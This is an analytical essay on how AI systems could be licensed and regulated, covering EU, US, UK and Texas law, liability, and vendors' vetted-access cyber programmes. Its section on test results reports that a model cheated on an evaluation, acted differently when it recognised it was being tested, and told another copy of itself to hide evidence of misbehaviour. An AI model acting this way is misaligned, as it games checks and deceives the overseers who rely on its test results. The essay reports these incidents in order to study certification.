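Under paragraph 8, an application counts as refused if the authority does not answer it. Treating silence as approval suits permits where a mistake would do little harm, because it stops a slow office from holding up harmless work. For intrusion systems, it would allow dangerous tools to be released because the authority had a backlog. But treating silence as refusal lets an authority block a test by ignoring the application, so the clause adds a deadline, after which the firm can go to court as if it had been refused in writing.

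### Police cameras in Europe

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has been in force since 2 February 2025. As published in 2024, it forbids police to use AI to identify people remotely and in real time in public places, for example by matching faces in a station against a watch list. It allows this where strictly necessary for three purposes: searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and finding suspects in certain offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

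These exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law adopting them, and a state may adopt only some. The police force must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Each use then needs authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and that it lasts no longer, and covers no more places or people, than it must. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, adds that two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It also points out that the ban applies only to police work, so a private company that scans faces to detect crime for its own purposes is subject to the Act's lighter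 rules for high-risk systems.

Under the urgency procedure, police may switch on the system before they have authorisation, for example when they learn that a kidnapper is about to take a child through a railway station. They must request authorisation without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 35* page, confines this to cases where getting authorisation first was "effectively and objectively impossible", and the police must explain why they did not ask sooner. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results, though they may keep material they acquired lawfully under another law.

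Until the authority answers, police who applied in the ordinary way therefore cannot begin, while police who began urgently may continue. The 24-hour limit applies only to the request, and Article 5 sets no deadline for the decision. A national law can and should set one, because otherwise emergency use can continue without authorisation for as long as the authority takes to decide.

Deletion is also only a partial remedy, because it removes the images but does not undo the effects of a mistaken stop at the station. It would achieve even less for an intrusion system, since deleting the firm's logs does not restart a ventilator that the test shut down. Part of the European procedure does transfer well. In an emergency, Article 5 lets the police delay registering the system but not the rights assessment. A hospital under attack might need its contractor's system within the hour, so a licensing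 law could let systems that already hold a laboratory certificate start urgently, with only the consent letters and the list of networks submitted later.

Member states are using the exceptions in different ways. Sweden's law, in force since 1 July 2026, requires police to get a permit from a prosecutor or a court, according to the Swedish parliament's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. A prosecutor who leads the investigation has an interest in whether the permit is granted, so someone may well ask a court whether the prosecutor's approval counts as independent authorisation. Italy allows real-time recognition only to prevent specific threats or find missing people, using a database built for each use and later deleted, as Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* reports. In Germany, the Bundestag approved a bill in July 2026 allowing it in cases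 of urgent danger to the state or an individual, but too few members were present for a final decision, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*.

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, quoted in Biometric Update, warns that measures "framed as exceptional can start to feel routine". Article 5 provides a way to check for this by requiring national authorities to report to the European Commission each year how many requests the courts and authorities decided, and the outcomes. If the courts and authorities almost never refuse, either the police are asking only in strong cases or the authorisation has become a formality, and someone would have to read the requests to find out which. A law on intrusion systems should require the same figures.

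### Congress as the licensing authority

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, proposes that Congress issue the permissions itself. Congress would forbid federal agencies to use AI in certain "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States. Before an agency could use a system for one of these purposes, the president would send Congress a description of it, with its test results, safeguards, permitted users and permitted modifications. Congress would negotiate changes and then vote on an ordinary bill that exempts only that deployment.

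The argument for requiring permission in advance is that no statute can define good judgement in an AI system, but legislators can examine a particular system, as senators examine a nominee for office. LawAI adds that one bad official can do only limited damage, whereas a single AI system might eventually do the work of a whole department. Its example is a system that combines camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications to find crimes and recommend prosecutions. A government could use such a system against its opponents and spare its friends, and a defendant would struggle to prove it.

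Using narrow AI systems would not need a separate vote, nor would testing and developing systems for the protected uses. The exemption for testing creates a loophole, because an agency could "test" a system on real suspects for years. LawAI recognises this danger and considers it manageable through drafting. One obvious limit would be to forbid investigating or charging anyone on the basis of a test.

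Under this scheme, a proposal is refused unless Congress approves it. Congress would face no deadline, would not have to give reasons, and could leave a proposal in committee indefinitely. That is easier to accept for the government's own powers than for a private business, because an agency has no right to surveillance software that Congress has refused it. The method would also be unworkable for hospital tests, which might number in the hundreds each year. As LawAI points out, the Senate confirms only senior officials because it has no time to confirm everyone.

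LawAI finds the most compelling objection to be that a gridlocked Congress would be judging complicated technology. It proposes a new research office with separate majority and minority staff, so that each party has experts it trusts. Those experts would help members understand a proposal, but members could still block it for unrelated reasons, and LawAI concedes that the office alone is unlikely to get Congress to act. LawAI also suggests that, in particularly risky cases, a breach of any safeguard could void the whole approval. But if a late report could void approval for a system that an entire department relied on, officials would be tempted to overlook the breach. They might be more willing to impose a smaller penalty, such as the suspension in paragraph 7 of the specimen.

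### Licences and free speech

In the United States, a law that requires a licence for an AI model may also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software counts as speech. Mark and Scher think that training algorithms probably do, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think that a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, probably do not. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an academic's encryption program, in which the appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine.

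If the First Amendment does apply, the outcome depends largely on whether the government is approving a product or suppressing research. A prior restraint is a rule that stops speech before it happens. A licensing scheme is an administrative prior restraint, and courts accept it if it has four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A scheme that ignores the content of speech and regulates only its time, place or manner does not need these safeguards. A law that classified AI research as secret would lead to classic prior restraints, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To stop a publication, the government would have to meet the standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case and show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

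The hospital's firm could run into both rules. If an agency refuses to license its system, the agency is controlling what a machine does to networks, and courts have repeatedly upheld rules on what software does, such as export controls on a program that simulated nuclear reactors. If the agency forbids the firm to publish a paper on how it trained the system, it is stopping people from sharing information. Mark and Scher find one clear case of a court blocking the publication of secret science. In 1979 a district judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. The episode also shows that an order against one publisher achieves little once others have the information.

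The judge in that case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that no comparable demonstration existed for AI. The government could now cite the compromise of Hugging Face in July 2026, but that was far less destructive than a weapon that destroys cities. Licensing requires less proof. If a court decided that a licence restricted speech by content, the government would need a compelling interest and a narrow rule. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack.

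Mark and Scher themselves set out a reasonable objection from critics. Most safety tests of language models examine text, so a rule that a model must refuse certain requests looks much like a rule about what may be said. Training a model to refuse them can also change its other answers in unintended ways. The objection is weaker for an intrusion tool, whose output is mostly commands to computers, than for a general assistant. Scher works at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, and a lawyer for a developer would probably assess several of these precedents less favourably.

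An applicant for a licence normally has to show that it meets the conditions, but the fourth safeguard requires the government to justify a refusal. The specimen reconciles the two by requiring the firm to supply the evidence (paragraphs 2 and 3) and the authority to defend its decision in court (paragraph 9). The deadlines in paragraphs 8 and 9 meet the requirement of promptness. A statute that treated silence as refusal and set no deadline would be open to legal challenge in the United States.

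Besides free speech, limits on agency power are an obstacle. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, courts have required clear authority from Congress before an agency regulates a question of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has that authority for AI capabilities in general. An agency that had it would still be slow. A significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review as a draft, 30 to 60 days in public comment and up to 90 more days in final review, a total of seven or eight months, not counting drafting. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. That would help an agency keep its test limits current, but public comment also lets firms contest a bad standard before it binds them. Congress should therefore at least require comment soon after an urgent rule takes effect.

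### What a test result can support

A licence is only as reliable as the test it is based on, and one of the most closely watched tests of AI systems recently produced three very different results for the same model. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its usual measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

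GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had run on this test setup. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests it had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

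Suppose a law required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would need one under two of the three scoring rules, which differ in how they treat cheating. Under the third, its estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. The statute would therefore have to specify how to treat cheating and which end of the interval to compare with the threshold. The upper end is the better choice for a dangerous capability, because it would require a licence here and give developers a reason to pay for more precise tests.

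How a test scores cheating should depend on what the licence is for. An answer taken from a hidden file is a failure if a buyer wants to know whether a model can write software honestly. For an intrusion licence, however, finding and extracting that file is a small example of the skill the law restricts, so counting it as a failure would make the model look safer than it is. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats, so an applicant who wrote the instructions could influence its own result. This is another reason for the laboratory to write them and to report every run.

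A model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends is harder to deal with than one that cheats openly. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being evaluated, and that this awareness reduced covert misbehaviour. A laboratory's result would then describe how the model acts when it recognises that it is being tested. METR later found that GPT-5.6 Sol also showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

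METR finds the visible misconduct somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. This is a problem for certification, because a model could earn a clean certificate either by being safe or by hiding its misconduct well. METR says that testing before release cannot distinguish the two without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

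This is a reason for a licensing law to require more than a score. For this evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without safeguards, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and reports of internal incidents. The law could require all three. It could also grant licences only to developers that do not train the model on its written reasoning. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding this practice, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI's lawyers had the right to approve METR's post before publication, which raises the separate problem of a certifier's independence.

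If dangerous systems learn to game a licensing test, a larger share of the systems certified will be dangerous. Suppose 100 systems apply and 5 are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. On average, 0.5 dangerous systems and 85.5 safe ones pass, so 0.6% of the 86 certified systems are dangerous. If gaming means the test catches only half of the dangerous systems, 2.5 pass on average and the share rises to 2.8%.

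| Share of dangerous systems caught | Systems certified | Dangerous ones among them | Dangerous share | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 5 | 5% | 100% |
| 90% | 86 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 41% |
| 50% | 88 | 2.5 | 2.8% | 97% |

The last column assumes that each dangerous system has its own independent chance of passing. It matters most when a single system could cause a disaster. Even after gaming, a certified system is very probably safe, and that might reasonably be enough for a hospital choosing a contractor. But a government responsible for all the certificates has a 41% chance of having approved at least one dangerous system even with the good test, and is nearly certain to have done so with the gamed one. It needs the logs, the power to suspend and the short expiry date because some of its certificates will be wrong.

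Applicants need an appeal because, on the same numbers, the good test fails 14 systems, of which 9.5, or about two in three, are safe. But repeated attempts also help dangerous systems pass. A system with a 10% chance of passing once has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. An authority should therefore let a rejected applicant challenge the test or fix the system, but not simply retake the same test.

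### When the model changes

Developers object that certificates become outdated, because they constantly correct and retrain their models and a certificate for last month's version may reveal little about this month's. Requiring a new certificate for every change would make systems less safe, since firms would put off security fixes to keep their licences. But if changes never required a new certificate, a firm could get a less capable version certified and then make it more capable.

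The usual reply is that an authority can approve changes in advance, within limits. LawAI suggests that Congress expressly allow changes that maintain core functions, improve the user interface or strengthen cybersecurity, and expressly forbid adapting a system to new and riskier uses. The authority could also approve a small deployment first and a larger one as confidence grows. In the hospital's case, the licence could let the firm repair its control software, improve its reports and shorten the list of networks without further approval.

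These limits work when an inspector can check them directly. The inspector can use a digital fingerprint of the model's file to tell whether anyone has retrained it, and the log to tell whether the list of networks has grown. A limit such as "no material increase in capability" is much harder to apply, because it depends on the kind of measurement that gave 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours for one model. Some changes also don't fit clearly into either of LawAI's two lists. For a security firm, teaching the system about newly discovered software flaws is ordinary maintenance, since a test that misses last week's flaws is of little use to the hospital. But the same update makes the system better at breaking into every other network that has those flaws.

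For changes of this kind, the authority could approve a procedure instead of each change. The firm would send each update to the laboratory, which would repeat a shorter series of containment runs, and the licence would continue if the system stayed within its networks. With 300 clean runs, the laboratory could be about 95% confident of a rate below one in 100, a limit ten times weaker than the original certificate's but available much sooner. The full 3,000 runs could follow at renewal. A firm that retrained its model every day would still spend much of its time waiting, so the law would in effect pressure it to retrain less often.

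## Defences, safe harbours and presumptions after the fact

A security firm that retrains its intrusion system every day would rather test the hospital's network now and justify the test later than wait for a laboratory to check each new version. An affirmative defence allows this, but the firm learns only afterwards whether the law protects it.

### How a defence works at trial

Suppose a statute makes it an offence to operate an AI system that can break into networks. Operators have a defence if they prove that the owner of every network the system entered had consented in writing and that they took reasonable steps to keep the system inside those networks. A firm uses such a system to test a hospital's network. The system strays into the computers of a company that maintains the hospital's scanners, and the company calls the police.

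The prosecutor first decides whether to bring a charge. A prosecutor who expects the defence to succeed probably won't, but the firm can't count on that. At trial, the prosecutor must prove the elements of the offence, which are the facts that make up the crime. In this case, the prosecutor must prove that the system can break into networks and that the firm operated it. If the prosecutor can't prove both, the firm is acquitted without having to call a witness.

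If the prosecutor succeeds, the firm presents its defence. It produces the contract, and its engineers explain how they confined the system. The prosecutor can cross-examine them and call evidence in reply. The jury then decides whether the firm has proved each part of the defence.

Suppose the jurors think there is a 40% chance that the scanner company had consented. They must convict, because the firm had to prove that consent was more likely than not. If the statute had instead forbidden operating such a system "without the owner's consent", the absence of consent would be an element of the offence. The same jurors would have to acquit, because a 40% chance of consent is a reasonable doubt.

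Even if the firm were acquitted, the scanner company could still sue for its losses. Pinsent Masons reports that, in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view, businesses can be liable for AI harms under English private law without intending any harm. Professionals who fail to use reasonable skill and care are one example.

### Arguments the British draft excludes

ControlAI's draft Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban AI able to disable the state, as well as work that improves certain "precursor skills". It has no defence for useful work. Under section 7(3), a person charged with intentional development cannot argue in defence that they intended benefits of any kind, that they followed a voluntary code or company safety policy, or that the work was an adjunct to research for other purposes.

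The exclusions apply only to the charge of intentional development. Section 7 also covers reckless disregard of the risk, and a developer facing that charge may still cite its safety policy. Section 8 requires the court to consider precautions beyond the legal minimum, but not those designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence after someone has built it. Filtering hacking manuals out of the training data would therefore count, but a stronger container for the finished system would not.

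ControlAI wants nobody to build superintelligence, so it makes sense for its draft to give no credit to a developer who planned to contain it. But the same rule would hurt the hospital's firm, whose main precaution is confining the system to listed networks. A court might well decide that this does nothing to prevent the development of superintelligence.

### Presumptions of recklessness

Under section 8, a person is reckless if their work carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping others to do so, and they ignored that risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. Two presumptions make this easier to prove. The court must presume a substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or had a material connection with one. The accused's breach of precaution rules made under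 section 13 also establishes recklessness, "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", if it happened at the time of the alleged offence and had a material connection with the risk.

Suppose the firm retrains its system on last month's tests, an engineer skips a compulsory filter on the training data, and the system becomes materially better at break-ins. If the prosecutor proves the skipped filter and the improvement, the presumptions can establish the remaining elements of a crime that carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, without proof that anyone at the firm had thought about superintelligence.

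The firm can rebut the presumption based on the skipped filter with evidence, such as a record that its staff had studied the risk and taken expert advice. The presumption of substantial risk has no wording about contrary evidence. A court might infer that the drafters left it out deliberately and treat the presumption as conclusive. The firm could not then argue that a tool for testing hospitals, even an improved one, is far from able to disable the state. Adding "unless the contrary is shown" would let it make that argument.

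Under the draft, breaking the rules counts heavily against a developer, but following them does not give it a safe harbour. The court must still consider whether the developer could have foreseen the risk and whether it ignored warnings or test results, so a careful developer cannot follow a set of steps and know that it is protected. A good reason for this is that regulations lag behind the technology, and a developer shouldn't be able to escape liability by following outdated rules. But the draft could instead protect developers who comply unless the prosecutor proves that they ignored a specific warning.

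Breaking the section 13 rules is also a separate offence, but only if the developer has no "reasonable excuse". The draft does not define the phrase or specify who must prove the excuse. A power cut that disabled a filter overnight might qualify, but a deadline set by the hospital probably would not. Section 8 does not mention reasonable excuse, so a firm that had one for the lesser offence could still be presumed reckless in a trial for the greater one. The excuse would presumably count as evidence to the contrary, but the court would have to decide.

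### Three things to prove at once

Section 22 makes an individual guilty of someone else's offence if the individual was partly responsible for it or took part in activities that contributed to it. Suppose the hospital's IT manager gives the firm the logs of its last test, and the firm uses them to train its system. The manager has contributed to an activity the draft forbids and could face the same charge as the firm.

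The same section provides the draft's only general defence. It is open to individuals but not companies, and the accused must show all three of the following:

- They had no intention of taking part in activities that "would or might" amount or contribute to an offence.
- They could not reasonably have known that they were doing so.
- They took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not.

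This defence adds little for many defendants, because a prosecutor who alleges intentional development must already prove intention, and someone who could not reasonably have known of a risk is hardly reckless. The defence matters most to people like the IT manager, whom section 22 makes responsible for another person's crime.

The manager would probably struggle to satisfy the second and third parts together. If she had no way of knowing that the firm would train on the logs, she had little reason to take steps against it. If she did take steps, such as asking the firm what it planned to do with the logs, the prosecutor can argue that she suspected something. The words "or might" make her position harder, because a person who commissions a test to find out whether a project is illegal knows that it might be. Even a clean result doesn't remove the problem, because no test can completely rule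 out that the project is illegal.

A court could reconcile the two parts in two ways. It could hold that someone with no grounds for suspicion needs to take few steps or none, which would protect a hospital receptionist who booked the firm's visit. Or it could protect people whose checks misled them. If the manager's standard contract forbade training on hospital data and the firm falsely assured her in writing that it had complied, she took reasonable steps and could not have known the truth. The defence can therefore succeed, but mainly for people who made routine checks before they had any particular worry. The firm's own engineers could not use it for work they knew would improve the system, unless they had no way of knowing that such work was illegal.

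The defence would be risky even for a manager with a strong case. If her lawyer gives her an 80% chance on each part, and the chances are independent, she has only about a 51% chance of proving all three (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A court might protect the presumption of innocence by reading "show" as requiring only some evidence, but she would not know whether it would until her trial. Removing "or might" from the second part would help, as would limiting the third to steps that a person in her job would normally take.

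### Reporting an accident

Section 23 requires the Home Secretary to create a scheme within six months of Royal Assent so that fear of being charged does not deter people from reporting accidental or unintended results. To benefit, they must show that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. The scheme must also reduce the liability of anyone who gives material help in investigating another person's offence, if they do so before coming under investigation themselves.

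Companies can use this scheme, unlike the defence in section 22. But the draft does not specify whether a firm that reports its own accident escapes prosecution or only gets a lighter sentence. A firm needs to know this before it tells the Home Office about an offence that carries a life sentence. The Act would also take effect three months after Royal Assent, and for up to three months after that, people could commit its offences with no scheme for reporting them.

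Section 24's protection for whistle-blowers has a drafting gap. It grants immunity from prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, on enforcement, but the bans on developing and deploying superintelligence are in Part 2. On a literal reading, an engineer who reported her employer could have no immunity for the offence she was most likely to have helped commit.

### What Texas protects

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, is much more lenient. Its main provisions are in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code, Chapter 552* (2025). They forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI in a way that intentionally aims to incite people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. They also forbid developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of either infringing constitutional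 rights or producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. Further rules bar government bodies from social scoring and some biometric identification.

Almost all these bans depend on purpose, and none forbids a capability. If the hospital's firm were in Texas, it would need no defence, because it incites nobody and has the hospital's consent. But a company that sold the same intrusion system to any paying customer would probably escape liability too, unless the state could prove that it aimed to encourage crime. The act also protects a defendant when someone else uses the defendant's system in a way the act forbids.

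A defendant also escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. The internal review counts only if the defendant substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology's generative AI profile. Complying with the framework is therefore not a defence by itself, because the defendant must also have found the violation.

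This rule removes a reason not to test, since otherwise every alarming result would be evidence against the company that produced it. But it is less useful under bans that require intent. A company that meant its chatbot to encourage crime already knows this without testing, and if the behaviour came as a surprise, the company probably did not break the ban. The protection makes most sense when managers discover what a rogue team has done, or for the few duties that do not require intent, such as a government agency's duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

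The act does not expressly require the company to fix what it finds. A company could discover that its chatbot urges users to commit crimes, leave it running and claim protection. The attorney general's best reply would be that the company now knows what the chatbot does, so keeping it online is a new and intentional violation. A requirement to stop the violation promptly would resolve this uncertainty. The act also creates a rebuttable presumption that a person used "reasonable care as required under this chapter". None of its prohibitions mentions reasonable care, so the presumption's effect is unclear.

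Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days. If the company cures the violation in that time, documents how, and changes its internal policies to prevent another, the attorney general cannot sue. This is sensible for a missing website notice but would be useless against an intrusion system that was attacking networks. The waiting period has no exception for emergencies and appears to cover court orders to stop as well as penalties, so the state would have to use another law. Each violation that a court considers incurable carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. The attorney general cannot seek a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed.

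Private citizens cannot sue under the act. State agencies can punish businesses they license, but only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended it. The act's strictness in practice therefore depends largely on the attorney general, who is elected. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won that office in the November election, so a company can't assume that enforcement will continue as before.

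Texas also runs a sandbox, a programme in which companies test AI systems without the state licences they would normally need. Chapter 553 of the same code requires participants to get approval from the state's technology department and any agency that would otherwise regulate the business. Approval lasts up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause, and participants report every quarter. The sandbox cannot waive the prohibitions in Chapter 552, so someone who has broken one of them cannot use it as a defence.

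### A model bill that made developers pay

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, offered Congress a harsher approach in 2024. Its proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, described in *Model Legislation* (2024), combined permits for advanced AI with new rules on civil liability. According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section commentary by the blogger thezvi, developers would have been strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless, with an exception for bona fide error, or honest mistake. The bill expressly ruled out the defences that the model was open source and that nobody could have foreseen that it would act against its developer's intentions.

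Under the British draft, by contrast, part of the defence is that the defendant could not have foreseen the offence. The difference is reasonable because people can go to prison under the British draft, while the American clause only determines who pays for damage. If an AI system wrecks a hospital's network in a way that nobody predicted, the hospital still needs the money, and the system's developer is a better candidate to pay than the patients. The American clause's effect would have depended on the exception for honest mistakes. If a court counted a failed safety test as an honest mistake, most of the strict liability would disappear.

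Most of the bill's crimes required the person to act knowingly. Someone who trained a model after the regulator refused them a permit faced 10 to 25 years in prison, while someone who used or improved a frontier model without applying faced at most a year. As thezvi points out, this creates a bad incentive. The hospital's firm would risk far less by never applying than by applying, being refused and carrying on.

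### When liability is enough

Defences only work if liability is a real threat. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out four factors for deciding when to rely on liability rather than advance regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they are likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

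The case for liability is stronger when a business understands its own risks better than an official does. The hospital's firm knows its own system and the hospital's network, so it can choose precautions that no general rule would list. This advantage is smaller for the most advanced models, because even their developers can't reliably predict what the models will do. Liability is also cheaper to run, since courts deal only with the tests that go wrong, while a licensing office has to examine all of them.

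A company's limited ability to pay supports the opposite conclusion when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a project with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion), but the firm can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $100 million (1% of $10 billion). A safety measure that cost $500 million and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but the firm's expected loss by only $50 million, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy it.

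The chance of avoiding a lawsuit reduces the incentive further, as does the chance that a defence will succeed. The table assumes that the changes are independent of each other and that insurers charge exactly the expected cost of a claim.

| Situation | Firm's expected loss | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm could pay for everything | $10 billion | 100% |
| The firm is worth $10 billion and always has to pay | $100 million | 1% |
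| It also has a 50% chance of escaping a lawsuit | $50 million | 0.5% |
| It also has a 40% chance of winning with a defence | $30 million | 0.3% |
| It always has to pay, but must also insure against a further $100 billion of harm | $1.1 billion | 11% |

The same arithmetic limits what a safe harbour can achieve. A legislature could offer this firm complete protection in return for better safety measures or a certificate from a private body, but the firm would spend at most $100 million to get it, because that is its expected loss. Compulsory insurance, which the Center for AI Policy's bill allowed the regulator to demand, raises that limit but leaves it far below the expected harm. Prison sentences might deter some people whom damages would not, because a director's freedom does not depend on the company's assets, but they would not deter a director who sincerely believes that the project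 is safe.

Liability should work well for the hospital test, by contrast. If the worst likely outcome is $5 million of damage and the firm has $10 million of insurance, it can pay in full. The hospital knows whom it hired, so the firm is unlikely to escape a claim. Liability would work badly if the system copied itself onto thousands of other networks, because the damage could exceed the insurance and many victims might never find out where the attack came from.

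In a 1983 working paper with the same title as his article, Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct controls. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack perfect information, and businesses don't always pay for the harm they cause, so each tool can make up for some of the other's failures. Recent federal bills put more weight on advance control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released.

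### Would the hospital's firm rely on a defence?

The best argument for defences is that they can protect good uses the legislature failed to foresee, without making a regulator process hundreds of routine requests to catch the unusual one. Suppose criminals lock a hospital's patient records on a Saturday night, and a firm's AI system might be able to recover them by breaking into the hospital's own servers. A licence to "test the security of listed networks" would not cover this, because its drafters did not anticipate a rescue. A defence for beneficial work done with the owner's consent would cover it, and the firm could start at once.

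Under ControlAI's British draft, the firm could attempt the rescue with its existing system, unless that system could seriously threaten national security. Retraining the system that night to get past the criminals' lock could be an offence, however many patients it helped, so the draft could block a rescue that most people would want to allow. Neither the attempt nor the retraining would break Texas's AI act, but that act also leaves the system's maker free to sell the system to almost anyone.

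When a firm runs tests routinely, the risk that its defence will fail adds up. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of leading to a prosecution, and the defence succeeds in 80% of trials. The chance of a conviction is then 0.2% per test, and a firm that runs 100 tests a year has about an 18% chance of at least one conviction (1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 0.18). The first few court decisions might clarify the law and reduce the risk, but someone would have to be prosecuted first. A cautious firm would probably leave the business, and its insurer might insist on it, while a criminal with a forged consent letter would carry on because he never planned to defend himself in court.

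The other serious objection is that courts act too late. The objection is strongest when liability depends on harm, since a court ruling cannot undo the injuries a failed test has caused to patients. It is weaker against a ban on building or training a system, because the police can intervene before anyone uses it. Even then, the firm proves its defence only after the system exists, and if the defence fails, someone may already have copied the system.

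A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by replacing the broad defence with a safe harbour for routine tests. A firm would qualify if it had written consent from every network owner, insurance for the largest plausible loss, and a log held by a third party, all of which it could check before starting. The broad defence could remain for emergencies such as the Saturday rescue. Neither protection should cover a system that could spread beyond those networks and cause more damage than the firm and its insurer could pay for. The firm should need a licence for such a system, even if it has to wait for one.

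## Permission tied to the user: vetted access to dangerous capabilities

Makers of the most capable AI models already run their own permission schemes, without waiting for a statute. The model keeps the dangerous capability, but its safeguards block most people who try to use it. The company loosens those safeguards for users it has vetted.

Suppose the hospital's security firm wants to run its test with one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form for businesses, asks for the company's details and a description of the work, and OpenAI then checks a government-issued identity document. The applicant warrants that the form's contents are true and promises to use the model only for authorised defensive work. If OpenAI approves, an administrator at the firm must then switch on the looser safeguards, which are off by default, for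 particular staff or projects. OpenAI monitors approved users and can suspend or end their access at its sole discretion, without a refund. OpenAI acknowledges in the form that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

### What OpenAI's approval unlocks

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added levels for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By June the program had two levels of approved access, described in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. One gave verified defenders the general model GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks on their work. The other required stronger checks and gave them GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for authorised penetration tests.

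In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for everyday defence, such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, while Red is for advanced vulnerability research and security testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models comply with advanced requests, such as getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue approval. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can get, complied with 95.0%. Blue approval helps defenders whose routine work OpenAI's filters would otherwise block, but on these figures it barely changes how often the model complies with the riskiest requests, so the hospital's firm depends on whether OpenAI approves it for Red.

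The same is true of GPT-6 Astra, a later general-purpose model. As of late November 2026, Astra kept its standard cyber safeguards even for users with Blue approval, unless they belonged to an organisation that OpenAI had also approved for Red. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so a researcher working alone can use Astra but normally cannot loosen its cyber safeguards. To use OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber model, an organisation needs separate approval on top of Red, and if it uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, it must connect from approved internet addresses.

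### How Anthropic chooses

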